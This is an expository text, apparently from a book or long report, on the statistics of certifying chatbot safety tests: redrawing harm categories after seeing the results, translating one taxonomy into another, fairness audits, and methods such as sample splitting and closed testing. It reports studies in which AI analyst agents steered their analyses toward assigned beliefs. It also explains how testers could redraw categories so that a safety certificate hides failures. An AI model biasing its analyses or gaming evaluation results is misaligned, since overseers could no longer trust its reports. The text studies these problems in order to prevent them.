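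A prompt and its answer can also belong to different categories. AILuminate gives each prompt one hazard but counts the answer as unsafe if it violates the rules for any hazard, and Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators that they need not decide which hazard's rules it violates. A home address revealed in answer to a prompt about violent crime therefore counts against violent crime, not privacy. If twelve equally common categories each have a limit of 0.55%, unsafe answers to privacy prompts make up at most 0.046% of all answers. But leaks of private information could make up as much as 0.55%, because they can occur in answer to any prompt. To limit leaks themselves, testers have to record the kind of harm in each unsafe answer and count the leaks over all 12,000 prompts.

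### Translating one taxonomy into another

Companies and regulators use different lists of harm categories, so someone often has to translate results from one list to another, and the categories rarely match one to one. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 safety filters onto a single taxonomy. Microsoft's "Hate" corresponds to two of the taxonomy's categories, insults and hate, which Amazon's filter labels separately. Google's "Sexually Explicit" covers only the more serious of the taxonomy's two levels of sexual content.

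da Cruz Filho and colleagues publish a mapping of AILuminate's 12 hazards into their seven classes. They merged hazards that had too little training data or that a filter would recognize by similar signs. The last column of the table shows what a test of 1,000 clean prompts per hazard would support if testers certified the seven classes jointly at 95% confidence.

| Class | AILuminate hazards | Added by the mapping | Joint limit for the AILuminate part |
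|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | Conventional weapons | 0.25% |
| Hate and defamation | Hate, defamation | None | 0.25% |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, sexual content | None | 0.16% |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | None | 0.49% |
| Sensitive information | Privacy, intellectual property | Leaks of confidential company information | 0.25% |
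| Harmful advice | Specialized advice | Other harm that takes the form of advice | 0.49% |
| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes | None | 0.49% |

The merged classes have lower limits because they contain more prompts, and those limits depend on the hazards inside each class staying equally common. da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the translation back to the 12 hazards "lossy but consistent". The loss appears as soon as there are failures: if the sexual content class has six, its limit is 0.50%, but because child sexual exploitation makes up a third of the class, the dilution bound allows 1.5% for that hazard. If the testers had kept the 12 hazards separate and found all six failures in ordinary sexual content, the limit for child sexual exploitation would be 0.55%.

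Classes with additions cause a different problem, because AILuminate contains no prompts written for the added part. If the added part makes up a tenth of the harmful advice that users ask for, a 0.55% limit on specialized advice guarantees only a 10.5% limit for the whole class.

The category boundaries also do not quite match. AILuminate lists the illegal manufacture of firearms under nonviolent crimes, which the mapping assigns to illicit acts, but the description of the physical harm class includes instructions for conventional weapons. Testers would therefore assign a prompt about making an untraceable gun to illicit acts if they follow the hazard code, but to physical harm if they follow the description.

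Testers who translate whole categories will not notice such cases. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how language models represent dangerous requests internally, sorts prompts from many benchmarks into eight dimensions this way. Each prompt inherits the dimension of its source category, and nobody labels it again. This is quick and easy to reproduce, but an error in mapping a category affects all of its prompts. Mo and colleagues found that translating labels directly introduced mismatches, so they relabeled their entire collection. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not measure how often their translated labels agree with human judgment.

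The results of da Cruz Filho and colleagues suggest that one of the seven classes, harmful advice, is badly drawn. On the full benchmark, every model they tested did poorly on this class, from very small classifiers to a filter with 8 billion parameters. The models recognized only about 14% of harmful advice and usually labeled the rest as safe or as illicit acts. If testers used such a model to sort prompts, about 86% of harmful advice would fall outside its own category, and testers could learn almost nothing about harmful advice from that category's limit. The researchers propose restricting the class to AILuminate's specialized advice and filing advice on committing a crime under the crime itself.

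## What goes wrong when categories are drawn after seeing the results

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues proposed a new boundary for harmful advice after seeing how badly every model did on the old one. This is a sensible way to improve a taxonomy, but if testers redraw a category because of its results and then calculate a limit from those same results, the stated confidence no longer applies. The formula assumes that the categories would have been the same whatever the results. If the boundaries depend on where the failures occurred, a "95%" limit can be false far more than 5% of the time.

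### One analysis is enough

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) illustrate the problem with psychology studies, including one by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink shirts as women at other points in their menstrual cycles. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that one so large would rarely arise by chance alone. But Beall and Tracy had combined two colours, and a pattern in only red or only pink would also have fitted their theory. They also had to choose which days to count as fertile. They used days 6 to 14, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest.

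Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, because their argument requires only that different data would have led the same researchers to a different analysis, not that anyone tried several analyses and kept the best. An error rate covers all the data sets that the researchers could have obtained. If they would have announced a finding about red in one data set and about pink in another, both count towards the rate of false findings. The researchers see only one data set, so each choice feels like the only reasonable one.

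In Gelman and Loken's notation, y is the data and φ (phi) stands for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to merge. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they collect data, so φ is fixed when they calculate the test statistic T(y; φ). Researchers who go fishing calculate T for many values of φ and report the best result. In a third case, written T(y; φ(y)), researchers do only one calculation, but their choices depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think most researchers who truthfully deny fishing do this.

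In a safety test, y is the record of safe and unsafe answers, and the taxonomy is part of φ. A tester who reads the failures may notice that most of them come from requests framed as stories, and give creative writing its own category. If most had come from medical questions, the tester might have separated those instead. Either choice is easy to defend, and the tester calculates only one set of limits.

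### Merging the failures into a larger category

Suppose a chatbot has 20 failures in the self-harm category, all of them among 200 prompts that use the story trick. The tolerance is 1%. The table shows the limits that different category boundaries would produce, each calculated as if it were the only one.

| Category | Prompts | Failures | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm requests inside a story | 200 | 20 | 14% |
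| Self-harm | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Self-harm merged with three clean categories | 4,000 | 20 | 0.73% |
| Self-harm without the stories | 800 | 0 | 0.37% |

The merged category meets the tolerance, and the statement about it is probably true. If the chatbot fails on 10% of the stories and on nothing else, the true rate in the merged category is 0.5%. But the limit is now less useful to an operator who wants to know about self-harm, because it covers the whole merged category. Like any limit for a broad category, it could also stop holding if the group with the higher failure rate became more common.

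Testers who choose the other three categories because their results were clean also benefit from any luck those categories had. Calculating the merged category's limit from the original twelve-category certificate avoids this problem. That limit is the average of about 3.5% for self-harm and 0.55% for each of the three clean categories, which comes to 1.3% and is above the tolerance.

### Drawing the border around the failures

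The last row of the table looks even better because the testers move the stories out of the self-harm category, perhaps treating fiction as a separate issue, and certify what remains.

In this example the remaining prompts may well be as safe as they look. If 20 failures were scattered at random over 1,000 prompts, the chance that all 20 would land in a particular group of 200 would be less than one in 100 trillion, so something about stories does cause failures. The main harm is that the certificate for "self-harm" no longer covers the requests most likely to go wrong.

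The limit itself becomes invalid when the failures are more evenly spread. Suppose the testers divide the self-harm category into ten subcategories of 100 prompts, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.5% in each. They drop every subcategory that produced a failure and certify the rest as a group, which therefore has no failures. If at least six subcategories remain, the zero-failure formula gives a limit below 0.5%, which is false. This happens in about 65% of tests, even though the testers calculated only one limit and labeled it 95%. Keeping all ten subcategories would have avoided the problem. For example, five failures in 1,000 prompts give a limit of 1.0%.

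The problem gets worse when testers can define categories more finely. If they can describe prompts by language, length, wording and topic, they can find a description that fits almost any set of failures, and then exclude whatever matches it. A chatbot that fails on 2% of all self-harm requests could end up with a failure-rate limit near 0.3%.

### Choosing among several reasonable lists

A third possibility is to switch to a different taxonomy without moving any boundaries. Testers could sort the same prompts by AILuminate's hazards, a regulator's list or a company's usage policy. Each list may be respectable, and someone else may have written it years earlier.

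If testers try ten lists, and each independently has a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, the probability of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A certificate is false when its limits are too low, so testers who publish the list with the lowest limits are likely to pick a false one if there is one. The chances aren't actually independent, because all ten lists sort the same answers. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the lists are nearly identical, to the union bound's maximum of 50%.

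Testers who know beforehand which ten lists they will consider can account for the choice by dividing the allowed error probability equally among them. With twelve categories of 1,000 clean prompts in each list, the limit rises from 0.55% to 0.78%. The increase is modest, but the guarantee covers only the ten lists that the testers named. To cover boundaries that nobody has thought of yet, testers need other methods that include the later choice in the calculation.

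### When a bad group looks worse than it is

People who search the results for weak spots make the opposite error. If a chatbot fails on 1% of all requests, whatever their type, and a critic divides 1,000 test prompts into 50 groups of 20, the chance that at least one group contains two or more failures is 57%. The critic can then report that group as a type of request with a 10% failure rate, ten times the true figure. On 200 new prompts of that type, the chatbot would fail about twice.

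This matters to developers as well as their critics, because a team may spend weeks fixing an apparent weakness that was only bad luck. Bad luck could explain the critic's two failures among 20 prompts, but not the 20 failures among 200 stories, which are too concentrated.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, demonstrate this error with simulated data. They gave each of 100 imaginary people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and simulated an algorithm whose decisions about them were correct 75% of the time. The attributes were unrelated to the decisions, so the algorithm was not biased against anyone. Yet for some attributes, error rates differed noticeably between people who had the attribute and people who didn't. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show a significant difference by chance. Two people in different groups could each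 find an attribute that seems to prove discrimination against them, and a defender of the algorithm could point to one that shows no difference.

### Evidence from fairness audits

Fairness audits compare how well a system works for different groups of people, so auditors make many of the same choices as safety testers. Meding and Hagendorff used data from a US survey of medical spending to train a model that predicts how much health care people use. They then compared its performance across 134 yes-or-no attributes.

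The model's error rate differed by 6.4 percentage points between racial groups. If race is the only attribute in the audit, the 95% interval for this difference runs from 2.7 to 10.1 points, which is clear evidence of a gap. If the auditors correct for all 134 attributes, the interval runs from −0.4 to 13.1 points and includes zero. After the correction, the 12.1-point gap in equal opportunity is also no longer significant, but the 8.4-point gap in statistical parity remains significant.

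A company that wants to appear fair could pad its audit with irrelevant attributes until the correction for multiple comparisons hides a real difference. Adding categories would hurt a developer seeking a safety certificate, who has to show that a failure rate is low. Each added category raises the upper limits on the failure rates, so developers are tempted to remove categories instead.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much an evaluator can gain by regrouping people and leaving some out. Using US census data, they trained 61,440 models to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored each model for racial fairness on a scale from 0, where its accuracy rates are equal for all groups, to 1, the worst possible result. They did this in 28 ways by combining three decisions:

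- whether to compare every racial group separately or white people with everyone else;
- whether to leave small or awkward groups out of the evaluation;
- whether to use all the test data or a subset, such as Los Angeles or US citizens only.

Each model and its predictions stayed the same across evaluations, but for 94.5% of the models the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they covered the whole scale. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and a perfect 0 in the most favourable one. Simson and colleagues found that merging all minorities into one group consistently hid unequal treatment.

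The size of these swings is probably due in part to chance. The score uses the largest gap between any two groups, and one racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could push the score to an extreme. The simultaneous limits in a certificate would reveal this problem, because a tiny group would get a very high limit, but not if the evaluator had already merged that group with a larger one.

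### Cheap searches with AI agents

Rerunning an analysis no longer takes enough effort to discourage long searches for a preferred result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the question, the size and presentation of the initial number, and the treatment of outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale she used, but the models' scores ranged from below zero, where the initial number pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could select three models from different companies and report a consistent human-like bias, or select others and report none.

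Safety testers face several of the choices that Vaccaro lists for researchers: how to word prompts, what to do when a model refuses, whether to retry a failed response, and how to turn free text into a score. Testers who fix only the names of their categories leave all of these choices open. If they decide after the test that an unreadable answer counts as safe, they can lower a category's failure rate without changing what the category covers.

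AI agents can now do the whole analysis. In an experiment that cost $1,558, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this disagreement came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Written reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, but mainly because they imitated those reports.

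Honest disagreement of this kind would not bias a certificate if testers picked a definition beforehand. But analysts may settle on definitions that give the answer they want, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They assigned AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The instructions asked for rigorous analysis without requesting a particular result.

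In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as they saw more results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which model to report. It appeared even when the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that no real relationship remained. On the original data, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views on immigration.

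Reviewers who saw only a summary of the final analysis could seldom tell that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. For 78% of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human experts who examined the report accepted it, though the experts often disagreed with one another. Readers of a harm taxonomy face the same difficulty. Even when the categories are all sensible and the arithmetic is right, readers cannot tell from the finished document whether the testers would have drawn the categories differently after other results.

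It is less clear how easily beliefs alone steer an agent. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), 4,946 runs with four language models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but telling them to look for support had a large one. The share of analyses that backed the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical. An automated audit rejected a third of all runs, which reduced the difference but did not remove it. Miao and colleagues required each agent to fit 100 models before choosing one, which may explain why belief mattered more in their experiment.

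The studies also differ on whether agents explore as widely as people. Gao and Xiao's agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that one agent, Codex, matched the variety of 73 human teams on the immigration question and another, Claude Code, exceeded it. Both agents reached conclusions broadly like the human ones. These experiments concern social science and finance, but drawing the boundary of a harm category is the same kind of choice as defining trading volume. An agent could try hundreds of taxonomies on a finished safety test in an afternoon.

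Agents can also help measure how unusual a published analysis is. Miao and colleagues have them generate many plausible analyses and calculate what fraction support a claim at least as extreme as the published one. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration were among the most extreme 5%. Applied to a certificate, the method would show whether a limit of 0.5% is typical of reasonable taxonomies or the lowest of a hundred, but it would not restore the certificate's confidence level.

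### New categories need new data

One objection to fixing harm categories in advance is that nobody can list every harm beforehand. Testers learn about new attacks by reading failures, so a taxonomy that never changed would soon be out of date. A similar worry is that preregistration would prevent unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like, provided they label the exploration as such and test what they find in a separate study.

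Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to researchers who say that science should report what it finds, even if other data would have led to another paper. But they point out that these researchers have to give up the stated error rate. Safety testers can therefore properly publish "20 of the 200 story prompts failed" however they came to notice it, but they can't redraw the category around that observation and attach a 95% limit from the same data.

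*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's essay, includes an example of a finding that failed to replicate on new data. The psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a large, statistically significant tendency for people with extreme political views to see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample with a plan they had fixed beforehand. If their first estimate had been right, the repeat would have had a 99% chance of reaching significance. Its p-value was 0.59, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

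False effects in AI experiments also tend to disappear when the experiment is repeated on another model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 language models. They used two tasks with no real effect, such as deciding which of two daily food logs had fewer calories when neither day was lower on average. Whenever a combination produced a false effect with one model, they tried it on the next model to be released. The effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In a preregistered trial with a model that did not exist when they wrote the plan, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

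Some of those effects were probably luck. In the food task, an effect meant that at least 53 of 100 answers went in the desired direction, which would happen 31% of the time with coin tosses. The effect carried over to the next model in 12 of 44 cases, or 27%, which is about what coin tosses would give. Categories that stand out by luck in a safety test should likewise stop standing out when retested. But a certificate covers one fixed system, so testers have to run new prompts on that system instead of waiting for the next model.

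Safety testers can collect fresh data more easily than many scientists. American Scientist notes that researchers who study wars or financial crises can't collect more of them, and that preregistration makes little sense for public data that everyone has already analysed. Testers can write new prompts within days. They need to define the new category in words and record how they will label prompts and judge answers before drawing a fresh sample.

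The original certificate remains valid after the discovery, because the testers fixed its categories before the test. They can also plan for additions. If they divide the allowed 5% error probability into 4% for the original twelve categories and 1% in reserve, the limit for a category with no failures rises only from 0.55% to 0.57%. A thirteenth category, discovered later and tested on 1,000 new prompts without a failure, then gets a limit of 0.46%, and all thirteen limits hold together with 95% confidence. This works however the testers found the new category, whether by reading old failures or after a public scandal.

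It stops working if the developers repair the weakness in the meantime. The repaired chatbot is a different system, so all thirteen categories need a new test.

Testers also cannot keep drawing fresh samples until a category passes, because ten samples can give almost the same 40% chance of a false limit as ten independent taxonomies. A dated plan helps only if it also commits the testers to publishing the tests that fail.

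## Guarantees that hold for categories chosen later

Testers who discover a new category can write new prompts for it or use a part of the original test that they set aside in advance. Other methods don't require setting anything aside, because their limits already cover every category that testers might later choose from a large set. Every method that allows this later choice has a drawback, usually higher limits.

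### Exploring on one half, certifying on the other

Before anyone reads an answer, the testers divide the 12,000 prompts at random into two halves. They study the failures in the first half and write down definitions for whatever categories they like. Then they sort the second half by those definitions and calculate the usual joint limits from it alone. The second half had no influence on the categories, so the 95% confidence holds even if an AI agent tried hundreds of taxonomies on the first half.

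The limits are looser because they use only half the data. With 12 categories of 500 clean prompts, each limit is 1.1% instead of 0.55%. For the chatbot with 20 failures among its 200 self-harm stories, each half contains about 100 stories and 10 failures, so the testers would easily notice the pattern in the first half and make stories a thirteenth category. The second half then gives a limit of about 21% for stories, 1.4% for the rest of self-harm and 1.1% for each of the other eleven categories.

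Testers can reduce this loss in two ways. If they use only a fifth of the prompts for exploration, a category with no observed failures keeps 800 prompts and its limit is 0.68%. Alternatively, they can test the original twelve categories on all 12,000 prompts and use a 1% reserve from the error budget to test one new category on the second half. The original limits then barely rise, and the limit for stories is about 19%.

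A small exploration set will miss rare weaknesses, though. Even with equal halves, a weakness that caused only two failures in the whole test has a one in four chance of causing none in the first half. The testers can also split the prompts only once, because splitting them again until the limits look good would bring back the problem of choosing after seeing the results. Variants of the same template must all go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

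Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest automating the exploration. The auditor uses a regression tree, which repeatedly divides cases by yes-or-no questions, to find groups with unusual results in the first part of the data. Each branch end becomes a group, which the auditor then tests on the second part. People can read the resulting categories and apply them to new cases.

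### What the overall limit already covers

Testers who didn't split the data can still get the dilution bound for any group by dividing the overall limit by the group's share. These bounds hold for all groups at once, including groups defined years later, because they all follow from the same overall limit. The testers need only the total number of failures and the group's share.

The table shows the resulting 95% limits for a test with no failures and for the chatbot whose 20 failures were all in self-harm stories. These limits assume that cases in use have the same mix as the test cases.

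| Group's share of all cases | Limit after no failures in 12,000 | Limit after 20 failures in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.025% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 2.5% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 25% | None |

This crude method works well for the group that contains the failures. Stories make up a sixtieth of the test, so their limit is 14.5%, only slightly above the 14% that the testers would get if they had named stories as a category in advance. The method works badly for a group without failures, because the testers have to allow for the possibility that all the failures are in that group. For example, the limit for self-harm requests that are not stories would be 3.6%.

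The overall limit is low enough if it is at most the tolerance multiplied by the share of the smallest group that matters. With a tolerance of 1%, a clean test of 12,000 prompts covers every group that makes up at least 2.5% of cases. Covering every group down to 0.1% would take about 300,000 clean prompts, while a single group named in advance needs only 299 of its own. Barber and colleagues' theorem on conditional guarantees suggests there is little room for improvement if every group above a certain size must be covered.

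The share has to be the group's share of the population, and testers who chose the group because of the results shouldn't estimate that share from the same prompts. They can draw new prompts and count those that belong to the group, without running the system or judging any answers. If 20 of 1,000 new prompts belong to the group, its share is at least 1.3% with 95% confidence. The testers must add this estimate's 5% chance of error to that of the overall limit.

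### Naming a large collection in advance

A one-sentence description can define a collection of groups that is larger than a list of twelve categories but smaller than the set of all possible groups. Suppose testers suspect that a chatbot's safety depends on the length of the request, but they don't know which lengths cause trouble. Before the test, they fix 100 length bands and count any run of neighbouring bands as a possible group, which makes 5,050 overlapping groups. The union bound divides the error budget among all of them, and a group with 1,000 clean prompts gets a limit of 1.1%. After the test, they can look at the results and report whichever range they find most interesting.

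If any two lengths can serve as boundaries, the number of groups is no longer limited by the bands, but many of these groups contain the same test prompts. If all 12,000 prompts have different lengths, ranges can pick out about 72 million different subsets of them. The union bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is only 18. For all possible subsets, the logarithm is about 8,300, so the same calculation would give no limit at all for a group of 1,000 prompts.

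The VC dimension measures this richness. It is 2 for ranges of length, because ranges can pick out every subset of two prompts of different lengths but can't include the shortest and longest of three while leaving out the middle one. In general, a collection with VC dimension d can pick out at most on the order of n^d subsets of n prompts, so d·ln(n) takes the place of the logarithm of the number of categories. (The full proof also has to deal with the fact that the sample determines which groups look identical.)

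Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a bound of this kind for all groups at once. The gap between a group's true and observed failure rates is at most of the order of

√((d·ln(n) + ln(1/δ)) / number of test cases in the group).

If the group has no failures, the square root disappears and the limit falls much faster as the group grows. But the constants are too large for a test of ordinary size. For a range of lengths with 1,000 clean prompts, the explicit formula gives a limit of 74%. Even a long finite list of categories with the union bound is far more useful in practice.

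Small groups need special treatment in any such collection. Some ranges are so narrow that they contain only one prompt, and if that prompt failed, the observed failure rate is 100%. No single margin of error could suit both this group and one with thousands of prompts. Older results applied one margin to the frequency of failures in the whole population, which is uninformative about a group until its share of the population is roughly √(d/n), as *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) explains. For ranges of prompt length and 12,000 prompts, that share is about 1.3%. Tosh and Hsu's margin depends on the number of prompts in the group, so no cutoff is necessary, but the limit for a very small group is still too high to be useful.

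### Cherian and Candès's bootstrap audit

The union bound wastes some of the error budget when groups overlap, because two nearly identical groups tend to mislead the testers on the same occasions. Cherian and Candès estimate the effect of the overlap from the data. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates repeated testing by drawing new samples from the results already collected. It needs the results on held-out cases, a collection of groups with finite VC dimension, a confidence level and a minimum group size. To find an upper limit on every group's failure rate, an auditor takes these steps:

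1. Calculate the observed failure rate in each group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each group, calculate how far its failure rate in the new sample falls below the observed rate. Scale this difference according to the size of the group, so that small groups do not dominate.
4. Record the largest scaled difference in any group.
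5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences do not exceed.
6. Convert this value back to each group's scale and add it to the observed failure rate.

The recorded differences show the largest amount by which a test might overstate any group's safety. If an auditor allows for that much error in every group, the guarantee still holds for a group picked afterwards. Above the minimum group size, the margin of error doubles when the group is a quarter as large, as in ordinary statistics. Below that size, it quadruples each time the group's size is halved.

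If a test finds no failures, every resample of it will also have none, so the bootstrap would add a margin of zero and report a failure rate of 0%. Cherian and Candès's proof excludes this case by requiring that the results vary within at least one group. The 95% confidence level is also approximate, and the approximation improves as the test gets larger. In one of their simulations with a nominal confidence of 90%, all the limits held at once in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% of trials with 1,600. For a system that almost never fails, the exact binomial bounds are safer.

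Besides the certification procedure above, Cherian and Candès describe a simpler version that only decides whether each group meets a tolerance, and a separate mode for flagging groups that perform badly. They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate, so the flagging mode controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group and sorts the groups by p-value, smallest first. With m groups and a permitted rate of 10%, the auditor finds the last group whose p-value is at most its position × 10% / m, then flags it and all the groups before it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) replaces the bootstrap p-values with ones from another large-sample method.

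Cherian and Candès tried both modes on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developers had argued that a high-risk label meant the same thing for black and white defendants. The audit certified with 90% confidence that black defendants with this label were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with it.

In a second audit, Cherian and Candès grouped 6,781 people by combinations of race, sex and age. They flagged groups in which defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk at a rate at least five points above average. Earlier work had found this error among black defendants. They traced it mainly to younger black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

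The 10% applies to the whole list of flags. Goeman and Solari point out in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2011) that a few flags picked from such a list can include a higher proportion of false ones. A journalist who reports only the three most striking groups therefore can't quote the 10% for those three.

### Closed testing

Goeman and Solari's alternative lets the analyst choose any set of hypotheses to reject after seeing the data, then gives an upper limit on how many of those rejections are wrong. It uses closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976.

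For a safety test, the method starts with a hypothesis for each category that its failure rate is above the tolerance. The testers then add every combination of these hypotheses, such as "weapons and privacy are both above the tolerance", and test each combination at the full 5% level. One suitable test pools the prompts from the categories in a combination. If two categories both fail more than 1% of the time, their pooled prompts are unlikely to produce very few failures.

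Suppose a certificate covers three categories of 1,000 prompts each, with a tolerance of 1%. Self-harm has two failures, and weapons and privacy have six each.

| Categories suspected of being above 1% | Prompts | Failures | Chance of so few failures at a 1% rate | Suspicion rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1,000 | 2 | 0.3% | Yes |
| Weapons | 1,000 | 6 | 13% | No |
| Privacy | 1,000 | 6 | 13% | No |
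| Self-harm and weapons | 2,000 | 8 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Self-harm and privacy | 2,000 | 8 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Weapons and privacy | 2,000 | 12 | 3.8% | Yes |
| All three | 3,000 | 14 | 0.09% | Yes |

The testers may reject a suspicion for good only if they have also rejected every larger combination that contains it. Self-harm passes because the tests reject all four combinations that include it. Weapons and privacy do not pass individually, but the tests reject the suspicion that both are above the tolerance. At least one of them must therefore be within it, although the testers can't tell which, so at most one of the three categories is above the tolerance. The union bound would have certified self-harm and left the other two undecided.

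The seven tests can each use the full 5% level without a correction because only one of the combinations consists of exactly the categories that are truly above the tolerance. The chance of wrongly rejecting that combination is at most 5%. If the testers don't reject it, the rule also stops them from rejecting any smaller combination inside it, so they make no false statement. Every conclusion is therefore correct unless that one wrong rejection happens, so an analyst can look through all of them and quote whichever seems most useful. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) notes that the analyst may revise the selection as often as desired.

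Goeman and Solari illustrate the benefit with 16 possible side effects of a drug. None is significant after the standard corrections. A researcher notices that three of the side effects with smaller p-values involve the digestive tract: diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting, and inflammation of the mouth. Closed testing shows with 95% confidence that the drug causes at least one of the three, even though the researcher grouped them after seeing the results. The calculation assumes that the side effects are independent, which Goeman and Solari admit is debatable.

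Choosing categories later still weakens the guarantee. In an example with body measurements, a standard search selects four of ten measurements as predictors of body mass. Closed testing supports only the claim that at least one of the four is truly relevant. If the researchers had named the same four in advance, they could have claimed at least two.

The testers also have to choose a test for the combinations before they see the results, and the choice affects what they can conclude. If weapons had 40 failures instead of six, pooling would make self-harm and weapons together look bad, and the testers could no longer certify self-harm, even though it had only two failures. A test that uses only the results from the better category in each combination would solve this problem, but the testers could then no longer conclude that at least one of weapons and privacy is within the tolerance.

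There are 2^n − 1 combinations of n categories. A computer can test all 4,095 combinations of twelve categories in moments, but it could not test every combination of 314 categories one at a time. Many tests have shortcuts. For example, if the categories are equally large and the testers pool failures, they only have to check the worst combination of each size. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends closed testing to the false discovery rate, so analysts can see a list of flags before they pick from it and choose which kind of error to control.

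Closed testing lets testers choose among categories but not redefine them. Testers can decide late to report on weapons and privacy together, but if they discover that stories are the problem, the guarantee covers that finding only if stories were already a separate category. Goeman and Solari require a finite list of hypotheses from the start, and Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, raises the case where the candidates are not known in advance. In that case, testers have to split the data or write new prompts.

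### Searching for the worst group

A natural way to prepare a collection is to list a few attributes and include all their combinations. Limits for each attribute alone are not enough, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) show with a simple example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Half of a population is black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A classifier approves all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, so separate audits by race and gender would find no disparity.

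With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are more than a billion such combinations. If testers fix the attributes in advance, the union bound still gives a limit of 2.4% for any combination with 1,000 clean prompts, and they can calculate the limit for any combination they are asked about. But to state that no combination exceeds the tolerance, they would have to find the worst one, and Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard.

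Their proof shows that finding a badly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. In the case of safety, if a chatbot fails unusually often on some group, predicting failure for that group's members works better than a prediction that ignores the attributes. Conversely, a rule that predicts failures well identifies a group with an unusual failure rate. Computer scientists already had strong evidence that this kind of learning is hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "has attributes A, C and F". Under standard assumptions, therefore, no fast algorithm can find the worst group in every data set.

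Real data are rarely the worst case, and ordinary machine learning often finds good rules. Kearns and colleagues used a data set of 1,994 US communities to predict which have high rates of violent crime. One algorithm repeatedly searched groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race, for one with an unusual rate of false alarms, and another adjusted the classifier in response. The resulting classifiers had error rates from 12%, with some unfairness, to 21%, with none that the search could find. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. The experiment shows that the search is practical, but it doesn't show that these results carry over to new communities, because they were measured on the training data.

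Because of the hardness result, a successful search is much more informative than an unsuccessful one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into an audit in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing the previous results. The auditor bets against the claim that the system meets its target in every group above a minimum size. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1%, and the auditor suspects that some group fails 10% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, draws a case from any group that is large enough, and multiplies the stake by 10 if the system fails or by 0.9/0.99 if it does not.

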